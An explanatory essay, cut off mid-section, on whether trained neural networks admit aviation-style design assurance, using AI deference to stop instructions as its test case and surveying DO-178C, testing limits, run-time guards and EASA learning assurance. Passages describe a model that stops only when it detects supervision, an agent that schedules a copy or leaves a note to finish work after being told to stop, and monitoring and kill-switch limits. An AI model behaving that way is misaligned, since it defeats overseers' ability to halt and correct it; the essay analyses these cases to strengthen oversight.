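# Whether trained neural networks admit any analogue of design assurance

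## What design assurance is, and why it is asked of AI deference

Design assurance is planned evidence that a system meets its requirements and does nothing harmful besides. The evidence comes from how engineers specified, built and reviewed the system. Regulators rely on it for equipment such as aircraft flight controls, where a failure could kill people and no practical amount of testing could show that failures are rare enough. Design assurance depends on access to the inside of the system. For example, a programmer wrote each line of a flight-control program for some purpose, and a reviewer can find out that purpose and check the line against it.

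A trained neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure sets from examples, rather than from lines of code that someone wrote. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether any analogue of design assurance can apply to it. Some would treat the network as beyond assurance and put simpler, assured components around it. Others would assure the data and the training, prove mathematical properties of the finished network, or study the weights until they can recover a design. The disagreement matters in practice for AI models that people expect to be able to stop. Deference here means a model's disposition to accept correction, oversight and instructions to stop from those entitled to give them. Developers can test whether a model stops, but passing the test doesn't show why it stopped.

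### From requirement to code in DO-178C

In aviation, a document called DO-178C sets out design assurance for software in great detail. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, trace the DO-178 series back to 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 introduced the current scale of levels, and RTCA, an American standards organisation, issued the current edition in December 2011. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) that following DO-178C is an acceptable way to satisfy the airworthiness rules for software, though not the only one.

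Engineers first analyse the whole aircraft, assess how bad it would be if a given function failed, and assign the software behind that function a level from A to E. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the number of objectives and the structural coverage for each level, meaning how much of the program's internal structure the tests must exercise.

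| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiple deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | MC/DC (explained below) |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people; crew close to losing control | 69 | Every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | Much heavier crew workload, physical distress | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | None |
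| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

From there the developer works down in steps. For an autopilot that holds altitude, the system requirement is that the aircraft stay within some band around the altitude the pilot selected. High-level requirements specify what the software must contribute to that, but not how. Low-level requirements give the logic in enough detail for a programmer to implement it in source code, which a compiler then turns into the instructions the flight computer runs. At each step someone reviews the result against the step above, and at the stricter assurance levels the reviewer must often be someone other than the author.

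Requirements traceability is the set of documented links between these steps. A reviewer can start from a requirement and follow the links to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. A requirement that leads to nothing is an omission. The reviewer can also start from a piece of code and look for the requirement that justifies it, which reveals any code that no requirement calls for. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C's review of high-level requirements in the same way. The high-level requirements must correctly include everything in the system requirements and add nothing extraneous.

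In practice, some code always lacks an obvious parent requirement. For example, a programmer may need a timer or a buffer that no one could have predicted from a requirement about altitude. Under DO-178C, the developer writes derived requirements for such additions so that others can review and test them like the rest. If an addition could be hazardous, the software engineers pass it up to the systems engineers, who may add safety requirements and repeat part of the analysis.

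### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Testing follows the same order. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) insist on this order in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to the previous edition of the standard. An engineer who writes tests by reading the code tends to treat whatever the code does as the expected result, and will never notice a requirement that the code doesn't implement. When requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, this points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

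Statement coverage is a weak measure because tests can run every statement and still miss an error. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program in which one input runs every statement but would produce the same result if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A therefore uses modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false item, and a decision is an expression built from conditions. MC/DC requires tests to use every entry and exit point of the program and to make every condition and every decision take both values. Its distinctive requirement is that tests also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

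Suppose a program raises the ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after landing, when the wheels are on the runway (A) and either the pilot has pulled a lever (B) or the automatic system has sent a request (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions make eight combinations, of which four are enough:

| Test | A: wheels down | B: lever | C: automatic request | Spoilers rise |
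|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so that pair isolates A. Similarly, TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C. In general, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* separate conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference matters in real avionics. Of some 20,000 logical expressions that Hayhurst and colleagues tabulate from five airborne systems, more than 16,000 had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests.

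Those four tests catch many errors, but not all. If the programmer forgot C and wrote "A and B", TFT fails; if the programmer wrote "or" for the first "and", FTF fails. But if the programmer misplaced the bracket and wrote "(A and B) or C", all four tests still pass, and they also achieve complete MC/DC on the faulty version. That program would raise the spoilers in flight whenever the automatic system sent a request. A test written from the requirement "never in the air" would expose the error if it included an automatic request, and so would a reviewer who compared the line with its requirement and noticed the misplaced bracket.

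The methods work best against unintended behaviour, meaning anything a system does that its requirements don't specify, when engineers use them together. If a programmer left in a routine that hands over control when it receives a maintenance code, a reviewer tracing the code back to the requirements would find none that matches it. Tests based on the requirements probably wouldn't trigger the routine, so the coverage report would show a block that never ran. A reviewer reading the source would also see it. The routine would go unnoticed only if all of these checks missed it, and each check relies on someone being able to point to a part of the program and ask what it is for.

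Software certified under DO-178 has a very good safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that investigators have attributed no commercial crash on record to a failure of such software. Rushby makes nearly the same observation, but adds that investigators have traced some incidents to faulty requirements that the software implemented. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function that could push the nose down. The engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Design assurance of software is strong evidence that a program meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements were right. The good record also doesn't show why the methods work. Rushby points out that DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for them, and that it becomes unclear how relevant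 past success is once engineers introduce new kinds of system.

### What testing alone can support

A simpler policy would be to run the system and count failures, but ruling out rare failures this way takes a long time. Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and that trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a run without failures would occur only one time in twenty, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore enough to support, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate below about three in a thousand.

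Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours of operation. If each hour counts as a trial, the formula requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that the first failure would take an expected 10 billion hours to appear, which is more than a million years of running one copy. They also examined a method in which engineers remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. For one experimental program, the trend reached the target only after engineers had removed 23 bugs, and finding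 the last of them would have taken over 300,000 years of running. Faster computers would shorten the testing only for systems that receive inputs rarely, and a flight-control system receives ten or more a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. Suppose a person with no prior opinion watches a program run without failure for a time *t*₀. The probability they should assign to its surviving a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so the odds are even that it will last as long again. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours already observed. Any greater confidence must come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini were strict about the usual sources. On their formula, a development method that has succeeded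 ten times out of ten has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far above one in a billion.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) did not conclude that design assurance fills the gap left by testing. They recalled their blunt paraphrase of the standard's position: the rules call for a very low failure probability, nobody can demonstrate it, and so regulators accept some other, insufficient method. They still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce the chance of failure. Cheaper computing had made long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and to whatever judges the answers right or wrong. Their criticism is fair. Design assurance gives reasons to think that particular faults are absent, but it does not measure a failure rate. Confidence in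 critical software has to rest mostly on those reasons, because testing cannot demonstrate such low failure probabilities.

### What a neural network is made of

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces any negative total with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of zero, the total is −2, so this function gives an activation of 0. Changing the second weight to −0.5 raises the activation to 0.5. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and AI agents, the input is text in numerical form, and the final layer gives a probability for every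 word or word fragment that might come next.

Training sets a network's weights, which usually start as random numbers. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers of language models first train them on large bodies of text, and then on examples of good conduct or scores for it, where good conduct may include stopping when told to. Engineers choose the data, the measure of error and the arrangement of layers, but they do not choose the purpose of any particular weight.

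Much of a deployed model is ordinary software. Programmers wrote the code that splits text into fragments, multiplies inputs by weights, and picks the next word from the probabilities. They also wrote the surrounding system that checks passwords, keeps logs, grants access to tools and can shut the whole process down. DO-178C's methods could apply to all of this, and for the shutdown switch they would be well worth the expense. But the multiplication routine runs the same few loops whatever the input, so a handful of tests can exercise every line and still provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, observes that such code contains little sophisticated branching. He also thinks "neuron coverage", which is based on counting the neurons that tests activate, is easy to satisfy and not very meaningful.

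*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) locates the break in traceability at the low-level design, which in a conventional program sits between the requirements and the code. For a network, the nearest thing to source code is the training process and the weights, and no requirements document specifies either. This seems right, but the paper overreaches when it also attributes the break to non-determinism, because a perfectly repeatable network would be just as hard to trace. With its weights fixed, a network already gives the same probabilities for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Most of the variation between answers comes from the word-picking step, which is ordinary code that an operator can set to choose the most likely word every time.

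Goodloe places the difficulty even earlier, in the specification. Engineers can refine "keep within this altitude band" into something precise enough to program and check. Nobody knows how to do the same for "recognise a hummingbird", so people train networks on photographs of hummingbirds, and those photographs are the only specification.

### A requirement to stop

Deference can be put to the same test if it is written as a requirement, R: when an authorised person tells the model to stop, it stops and does not work against the instruction. The second condition matters for a model that acts through tools. An agent that schedules another copy to finish its current job and then halts has stopped, in a sense, but it has violated R by working against the instruction.

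R is clearer than "recognise a hummingbird" and vaguer than an altitude band. A person can usually judge whether a model complied, but there is no agreed way to express "authorised", "tells" and "work against" in terms of a network's numerical inputs and outputs. R therefore resembles a high-level requirement with no low-level requirements beneath it. It also has no assurance level, because the harm from a failure depends on how the model is used. Writing two more lines of a poem after an instruction to stop harms nobody, but continuing to alter the controls of a power station could do great harm. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety is a property of a system in its environment, and that this is why the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software separately. A general-purpose model goes into many systems that its developer has not seen, so the developer is poorly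 placed to judge how bad a failure of R would be.

The obvious evidence for R is behavioural evaluation, which judges the model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. An evaluator gives the model tasks, interrupts with an authorised instruction to stop, and records what happens. The natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which Littlewood and Strigini recommend for equipment that acts only when called upon, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. Ten thousand trials without a failure would put that probability below about 3 in 10,000. If users gave a million stop instructions a day, that bound would still allow 300 failures daily. The protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. Testing alone would need 30 million trials without a failure to support that figure.

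More trials would tighten the bound, but only for conditions like those of the trials. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test results predict reliability in use only if the test inputs are representative of use, and this condition matters in practice for trained models. Suppose one model stops whenever an authorised person tells it to, while another does so only when there is also some sign that people are watching. If every trial contains such a sign, both models produce the same perfect record. In unsupervised use the second model fails every time, and the figure of 3 in 10,000 does not apply to it.

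Hayhurst and colleagues describe the same weakness in ordinary testing. Two tests of a decision, one with both conditions true and one with both false, cannot distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", or from A alone. They also give two ways to program a monitor for a red traffic light: report red when the red lamp is lit, or report red when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is. The two always agree on a working signal, but if the power fails, only the second reports red. Anyone who reads the two lines can see this difference without waiting for a power cut, because they check different lamps.

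When a test of code is ambiguous, the evaluator can vary one condition while holding the others fixed, and can read the list of conditions from the program. With a neural network, the evaluator has to guess the list. The model might respond to signs of supervision, the wording of the instruction, how nearly finished the task is, or a resemblance between the scene and its training examples, and nobody can show that the list is complete. Some of these conditions are also hard to vary. For example, it is difficult to build a trial that the model could not recognize as a trial, and the evaluator cannot easily confirm that a given trial meets that standard.

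Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that where people need very high confidence, testing is insufficient by itself, and assurance requires a thorough understanding of how the critical parts work inside. For R, that would mean identifying what in the network produces the stopping and showing that it responds to the authority of the person giving the instruction, rather than to something that merely accompanied that authority in the tests. Training produces the weights but no record of what produces the stopping or what it responds to.

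## The view that a trained network must be guarded because it cannot be assured

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, without a record of what in a network produces its behaviour, engineers should build the rest of the system so that safety depends on the network as little as possible. They call this the dependability perspective, and engineers had already taken much the same approach when critical systems needed bought-in software of uncertain origin. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks confidence in the network itself through careful training, analysis and testing, and they see merit in both.

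### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five premises, and the rival views reject it at different points.

| Premise | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| Some uses of AI need very high confidence that harmful failures are rare. | Nobody, for uses such as flight control. Many other uses need less. |
| Testing alone cannot supply that confidence. | None of the rival views |
| The rest must come from a thorough understanding of how the component works inside. | Those who would assure the data and training, and those who would prove properties of the finished network |
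| Nobody can currently reach that understanding of a trained network. | Those who would recover a design by interpretability |
| A simpler component, which engineers do understand, can keep the system safe whatever the network does. | Anyone who thinks the harm in question is too hard for a simple component to recognise |

Bloomfield and Rushby support the premise about understanding with a calculation. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only even odds of another *n*. But if reviewers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then on a cautious statistical treatment *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. A manufacturer that needs confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service could get it from 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and a first year of service without a failure would then support confidence in the second.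 The 95% is a subjective judgement, so Littlewood and Strigini's complaint that nobody has measured how well the recommended practices work applies here too. Reviewers of a trained network, however, have no basis for even a subjective judgement of this kind, so they are left with even odds.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that finding and correcting failures can make up for not understanding a learned system. They use an example from the safety engineer Phil Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, practically all the first system's faults have caused failures, and the developer can remove them. Only about 1% of the second system's faults have done so, so correcting them barely changes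 the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect learned systems to resemble the second, because unusual situations do not seem to run out as engineers collect more of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that none of the rival approaches can yet assure a network. Developers who rely on good training data hope that a network which is right on its examples will be right on similar cases, but no strong method guarantees this. Proofs work for small networks, but the larger tasks have no formal specification that a network could be proved to meet. Interpretability researchers have linked some learned concepts to groups of neurons, which Bloomfield and Rushby welcome but consider well short of what assurance needs. These are judgements about the present state of research, and progress is most likely to change the one about interpretability. A very capable network that rarely fails is just as hard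 to assure, and people are more likely to remove the checks around it. The argument for guarding therefore does not depend on Bloomfield and Rushby's low opinion of language models, which they describe as having no model of the world.

Darren Cofer, an engineer at the aerospace company Collins, supports the diagnosis on certification grounds. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) argues that no one can trace a network's layers, neurons and weights, or the individual lines of code that run it, to specific requirements. He concludes that the traceability objectives are irrelevant to networks. Engineers choose the number of layers to improve the whole network's performance, not to meet a particular requirement about altitude or runway signs. If a regulator insisted on a link from each weight to a requirement, the developer could only produce paperwork with no evidence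 behind it.

Cofer thinks a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could meet even level A if developers justified the absence of unintended behaviour by proof or by extremely dense testing, so he does not infer that every network needs a guard. He has worked on such proofs for collision avoidance. He thinks complex networks, such as those that interpret images, cannot yet meet these objectives. The loss of traceability therefore removes one source of evidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion also requires that nothing else can replace it.

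### How a guard works

A guard is a simpler, separately assured component that checks or overrides a less trusted one. Run-time assurance is the practice of relying on such checks while the system operates, instead of establishing beforehand that the untrusted component will always behave correctly. The untrusted component can be a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of an automatic system, containing no machine learning, that monitors an aircraft's position relative to the ground and takes over from the pilot when a collision is near.

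Cofer describes a flight demonstration in which the untrusted component was a neural network that planned how to avoid another aircraft. The system worked in five steps:

1. A detection system received the other aircraft's position and raised an alert.
2. The neural planner and a backup planner each produced an avoidance plan.
3. A run-time monitor predicted the other aircraft's path, and the path its own aircraft would follow under each plan.
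4. The monitor assessed whether those paths kept the two aircraft safely apart.
5. A selector chose the neural plan or the backup plan, and the autopilot flew the one selected.

The tests included a deliberately defective network. If such a network produced a dangerous plan at every encounter, the aircraft would fly the backup plan every time, safely but perhaps by a longer route. The safety argument assumes that the predictions, assessment and selector are correct and that a safe plan is available, but it assumes nothing about the neural planner. The backup may not need much trust either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a system that combines an unverified controller with an unverified backup and maintains safety by checking, in flight, that the backup's sequence of commands remains safe permanently.

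A guard can do better when the right answers are already known. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) starts from large tables that give the correct collision-avoidance advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. The full-scale tables are too big for current aircraft computers, so a network stores the advice in compressed form and gets at least 97% of it right. The developers compare the network with the table at every grid point and keep the table's entries for the points the network gets wrong. In operation, the system checks this short list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The output is then correct at every grid point, however badly the network learned. The method works because the table is a complete specification, which most tasks given to networks lack.

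Most guards need a rule and some view of the world, and the view is often the harder part. Bloomfield and Rushby's favourable case is a geofence, a boundary that an unmanned aircraft must not cross. Conventional navigation equipment can establish where the aircraft is, and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because recognising pedestrians and other road users usually takes another network. If the guard uses the same view of the road as the system it checks, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that view. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider such a guard assurable, however carefully engineers verify its code.

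A simple radar that triggers the emergency brakes avoids this dependence but is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, imagine a car that correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The radar detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes, which could cause a collision from behind. They suggest a middle layer, also built with machine learning, that would have treated the object as a possible hazard and changed lanes earlier.

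This arrangement of layers is called defence in depth, and nuclear power stations have long used it. One system runs the plant, a second steps in to keep it within safe limits while it goes on operating, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system carries the safety guarantee. For the middle layer, engineers just have to show that it makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which is much easier. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a network can go in the middle layer even though they consider it impossible to assure, because it can make the system more usable and the last layer still works if the network fails.

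Multiple guards also have to be coordinated. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines an aircraft whose neural controller has three guards: an automatic one for collisions and geofences, another for limits such as speed and angle of attack, and a human safety pilot. Designers must set the first guard's thresholds inside those of the other two. Otherwise the guards could interfere with one another, or the pilot could take over while the first guard was still responding.

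### Two networks in place of one

When no conventional component can do the checking, engineers can compare the outputs of two networks. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, does this for a system that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. An earlier version only gave pilots information, and the researchers assigned it design assurance level D. The new version could trigger a warning or automatic braking, for instance if the aircraft were about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, so it required level C.

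The researchers tried to make the two networks as different as they could. One finds and classifies signs in a single stage and the other in two. Different people developed them, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from two different flight simulators. A conventional monitor compares the outputs and marks the result as invalid if the networks classify the sign differently or if their bounding boxes overlap too little. The researchers set the overlap threshold low enough to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

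By their analysis, this arrangement allows the system as a whole to meet level C even though each network meets only level D. Of the 23 objectives they examined that apply at level C but not at level D, they met 14 directly and covered another four by testing the networks themselves rather than the final executable code. They justified the remaining five, including tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and measuring structural coverage, by pointing to the architecture. The second network and the monitor therefore replace evidence that Cofer says cannot be obtained from a network.

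How good a substitute they are depends on whether the networks fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate level D with a failure rate of one in a thousand and level C with one in a million. Suppose each network misreads one sign in a thousand, and let *q* be the chance that the second makes the same mistake on an image the first has misread. The monitor misses an error only when both networks make it, so the rate of undetected errors is 0.001 × *q*. If the failures are independent, *q* is at most 0.001 and the rate is at most one in a million. If the second network shares 5% of the first one's mistakes, the rate rises to 50 in a million, and if it shares half of them, to 500 in a million, which is half the error rate of a single network.

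The two networks are quite likely to share some mistakes, because some images are hard for any network and because both sets of training images can have the same gap. Both sets had to satisfy one list of requirements, which named three airports, four kinds of weather, and four times of day (morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk), but not night. If an airline used the system at night, conditions could be unlike any in either training set, and the networks' differences in architecture and programming language might not help. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any developer's test set had included such an event.

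Testing cannot easily show that *q* is small either. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, showing that *q* is below 0.001 takes 3,000 images that the first network misread, with the second never making the same mistake. Finding that many takes about 3 million images. Testing the combined system directly for one undetected error in a million would also take 3 million, so arguing from independence saves no testing. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the two networks' boxes overlap, but not how often both networks misread the same image in the same way. Two networks are very probably safer than one, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept, but the study does not measure how much safer.

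### A guard for the requirement to stop

R can be divided into stopping when told to and not working against the instruction. A guard can enforce the stopping. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a working example, a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system goes down, model output stops too. Engineers can review and test this mechanism as they would any other critical software, and it works whether or not the model is disposed to stop. Uncertainty about why a model stopped in tests therefore matters much less for this half of R.

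The switch only covers computers it is connected to, and it acts only after someone has decided to use it. That decision can come much later if the problem has to be detected first. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. Together, these steps can take an hour, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

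A guard cannot yet check the second half of R, that the agent "does not work against the instruction", but engineers can replace parts of it with narrower rules. After a stop instruction, no program that the agent started may continue to run. The agent may not change the schedule of future jobs or the settings of the monitoring system. It may connect only to machines on a fixed list, which is a kind of geofence. Conventional software can enforce these rules because each concerns an event that a computer can record exactly. Together they would catch the agent from the previous section that schedules another copy to finish its job.

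Guards would not catch everything. Suppose an agent, before anyone tells it to stop, leaves a note in a shared folder that leads a second agent to complete the task. The note could be a normal handover, which is ordinary and useful work, or a way around a future stop. The difference depends on the note's content, its timing and what the first agent had reason to expect, so a rule about writing files cannot distinguish the two. A ban on all notes would be enforceable, but it would make the agent much less useful, and the agent would still have other ways to influence what happens after it stops.

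Real incidents show why checking one action at a time is too weak. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts problems that led the company to pause internal use of a model trained for long tasks. In one example, each step could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the outcome of the whole sequence. The company sensibly added monitoring of whole sequences, but judging what a sequence is working toward requires interpreting the actions, which at present generally takes another AI model.

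Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that guards which apply general rules to general-purpose models can give only weak assurance. For example, when someone asks a language model to rewrite a text, the guard may be unable to tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving a draft or a plagiarist. The calculation for shared mistakes also applies to a monitoring model, because if it learned from much the same text as the agent, the same unusual situations may mislead both. A monitor that reads the agent's internal activity, as the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring does, is even harder to call independent of the agent.

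### Safe use of AI in place of safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby would reply that R is a requirement on the wrong thing. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention moves from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as AI makes up more of a system, and they argue that it should move the other way. They call alignment of opaque models, the effort to give them the right aims, an intractable problem and urge engineers to stop pursuing it as the route to safety. Their report of a few months earlier was more cautious. It called assurance of trustworthy AI behaviour infeasible in most current applications but welcomed further research. The evidence they give supports the earlier position.

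The reply works well where a system has one known purpose. If an agent adjusts the controls of a power station, its operator does not have to establish that the agent defers, because the requirement can apply to the plant instead. A conventional interlock can ensure that no command outside a safe range reaches the controls, and that no command from the agent reaches them after a stop instruction. Engineers can choose an assurance level for the interlock because they know what the plant can do.

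The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose agent that writes software, sends messages and does research on a person's behalf. No list of dangerous commands covers that work, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour there is hard to specify and check. They expect the checking to involve more AI, and call for checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Showing that a checker is more reliable, however, would require assuring a trained network, at least for the narrower job of checking. Conventional guards can still limit the damage by cutting the power and restricting the agent's access. But within the access the agent needs for its work, the second half of R depends on the agent's disposition or on a checker whose reliability nobody has yet established.

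## The view that assurance can move to the data and the training process

Bloomfield and Rushby rely on guards because no reviewer can read a network's weights as they would read code. Aviation regulators have also been working on a different response, in which reviewers examine the choices people made to produce the weights, such as which data to train on, how to measure error and what to test. This might make up for some of what reviewers lose when there is no design to read.

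The most detailed account of this approach is *Concept Paper Issue 02* (2024), guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. EASA calls the approach learning assurance and defines it as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise and be robust. A network generalises if it does well on inputs that were not in its training data, and is robust if it still does well when inputs are noisy or unusual. The definition does not require anyone to know how the network arrives at its answers.

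### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw design assurance as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's version is a W because the developer goes down and up twice, once to train and test the network and once to turn it into aircraft software and test that.

| Step | What the developer does | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
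| Requirements | States what the network must do and how good its data must be | High-level requirements, which remain, and some low-level ones |
| Operational design domain | Lists the conditions the network must handle | The rest of the low-level requirements |
| Data management | Collects, labels, checks and divides the data | Detailed design and its review |
| Training | Fixes the settings, trains candidates and picks one | Writing the code |
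| Verification of the trained model | Tests the network on data it has not seen | Tests from requirements; review of the code has no real counterpart |
| Implementation | Converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer | Compiling, with DO-178C still in force |
| Verification again | Repeats the tests on that computer and checks that they covered the domain | Tests of the finished program, and structural coverage |

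*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report for the FAA, takes as its example a network that uses camera images taken after touchdown to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and at what angle. A developer taking this network through EASA's process would start, as usual, with requirements for how accurate and how fast the estimates must be. The developer would then add requirements for the data, such as the resolution of the images, the accuracy of their labels and the independence of the test images from the training images. The data requirements are the most detailed instructions anyone writes about what the network should learn. Requirements that emerge during data work or training go to the engineers who assess the system's safety, as derived requirements do under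 DO-178C.

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the runway network, it might include limits on time of day, weather, brightness and camera blur. Paul and colleagues' results show why these limits matter. On their score, which is based on squared error, lower is better. A network trained only on afternoon images scored 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night ones. Another, trained on all four lighting conditions in the data, scored between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. A developer following EASA's process could collect more night images or exclude night from the domain. Either decision would be on record, and experts would have to review it.

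Data management produces a training set, a validation set and a test set. The developer trains on the first, uses the second to choose between candidate networks, and keeps the third for the end. Reviewers check that the labels are right, that the data cover the domain, and that conditions appear in the right proportions. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. If the developer retrains after a poor test result, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may have to collect a new one.

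Training takes the place of writing code. The developer documents the arrangement of layers, the learning algorithm, the measure of error and the starting values, and keeps records of each run. EASA also wants evidence that the process is repeatable, meaning that changing a few training examples or the random starting numbers would not produce a very different network. Programmers do not have to show this, because a reviewer can read their code.

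The trained network then has to pass tests based on its requirements, including tests with snow or fog, sensor noise, inputs from outside its domain, and inputs constructed to mislead it. Once it passes, engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, sometimes storing the weights less precisely, and repeat the tests to make sure the conversion didn't make it perform worse.

EASA acknowledges that all this may still leave the inner design of a neural network too opaque. It therefore adds objectives for explaining the network's results and, where those also fall short, allows a monitor with a conventional backup to cover the remaining risk. EASA uses this guard to supplement the evidence about the network, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety argument to rest on the guard.

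### From requirement to data to model version

Requirements can still be traced, though in a different form. Suppose the runway estimates are required to be accurate at night. A reviewer can trace this requirement to the time-of-day entry in the operational design domain, then to a requirement for night images, and then to the 45,118 night images in Paul and colleagues' training data. Records of each processing step link those images to their source, and records of the training run link them to a numbered version of the network. EASA requires the developer to keep the data sets and tools under version control along with the network.

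Investigators can also follow the links in reverse. If an aircraft drifts off the centre line in heavy rain, they can establish which version of the network it carried, which data produced that version, and whether any of the images showed heavy rain. They might find a gap in the data, a labelling error or a fault in the conversion. This evidence is useful, and informal development often doesn't record it.

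However, the reverse links start from a version of the whole network, whereas in conventional software they can start from a single line of code. A reviewer of the runway network can find out why any given image is in the training set, but not why a given group of weights is in the network. If the network had learned to judge its position partly from a hangar beside the runway, no requirement would justify what it had learned, even though every image might have a good reason to be in the training set. Data traceability can show that the training set contains nothing reviewers recognised as unwanted, but it cannot show that the network learned nothing unwanted from it.

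### A bound on error in use

EASA's objective LM-04 addresses this gap statistically. It requires the developer to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network could do in use than it did in development. If *G* is the error rate in use minus the error rate in development, a bound means that *G* is smaller than some number with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance that the data were unrepresentative by bad luck.

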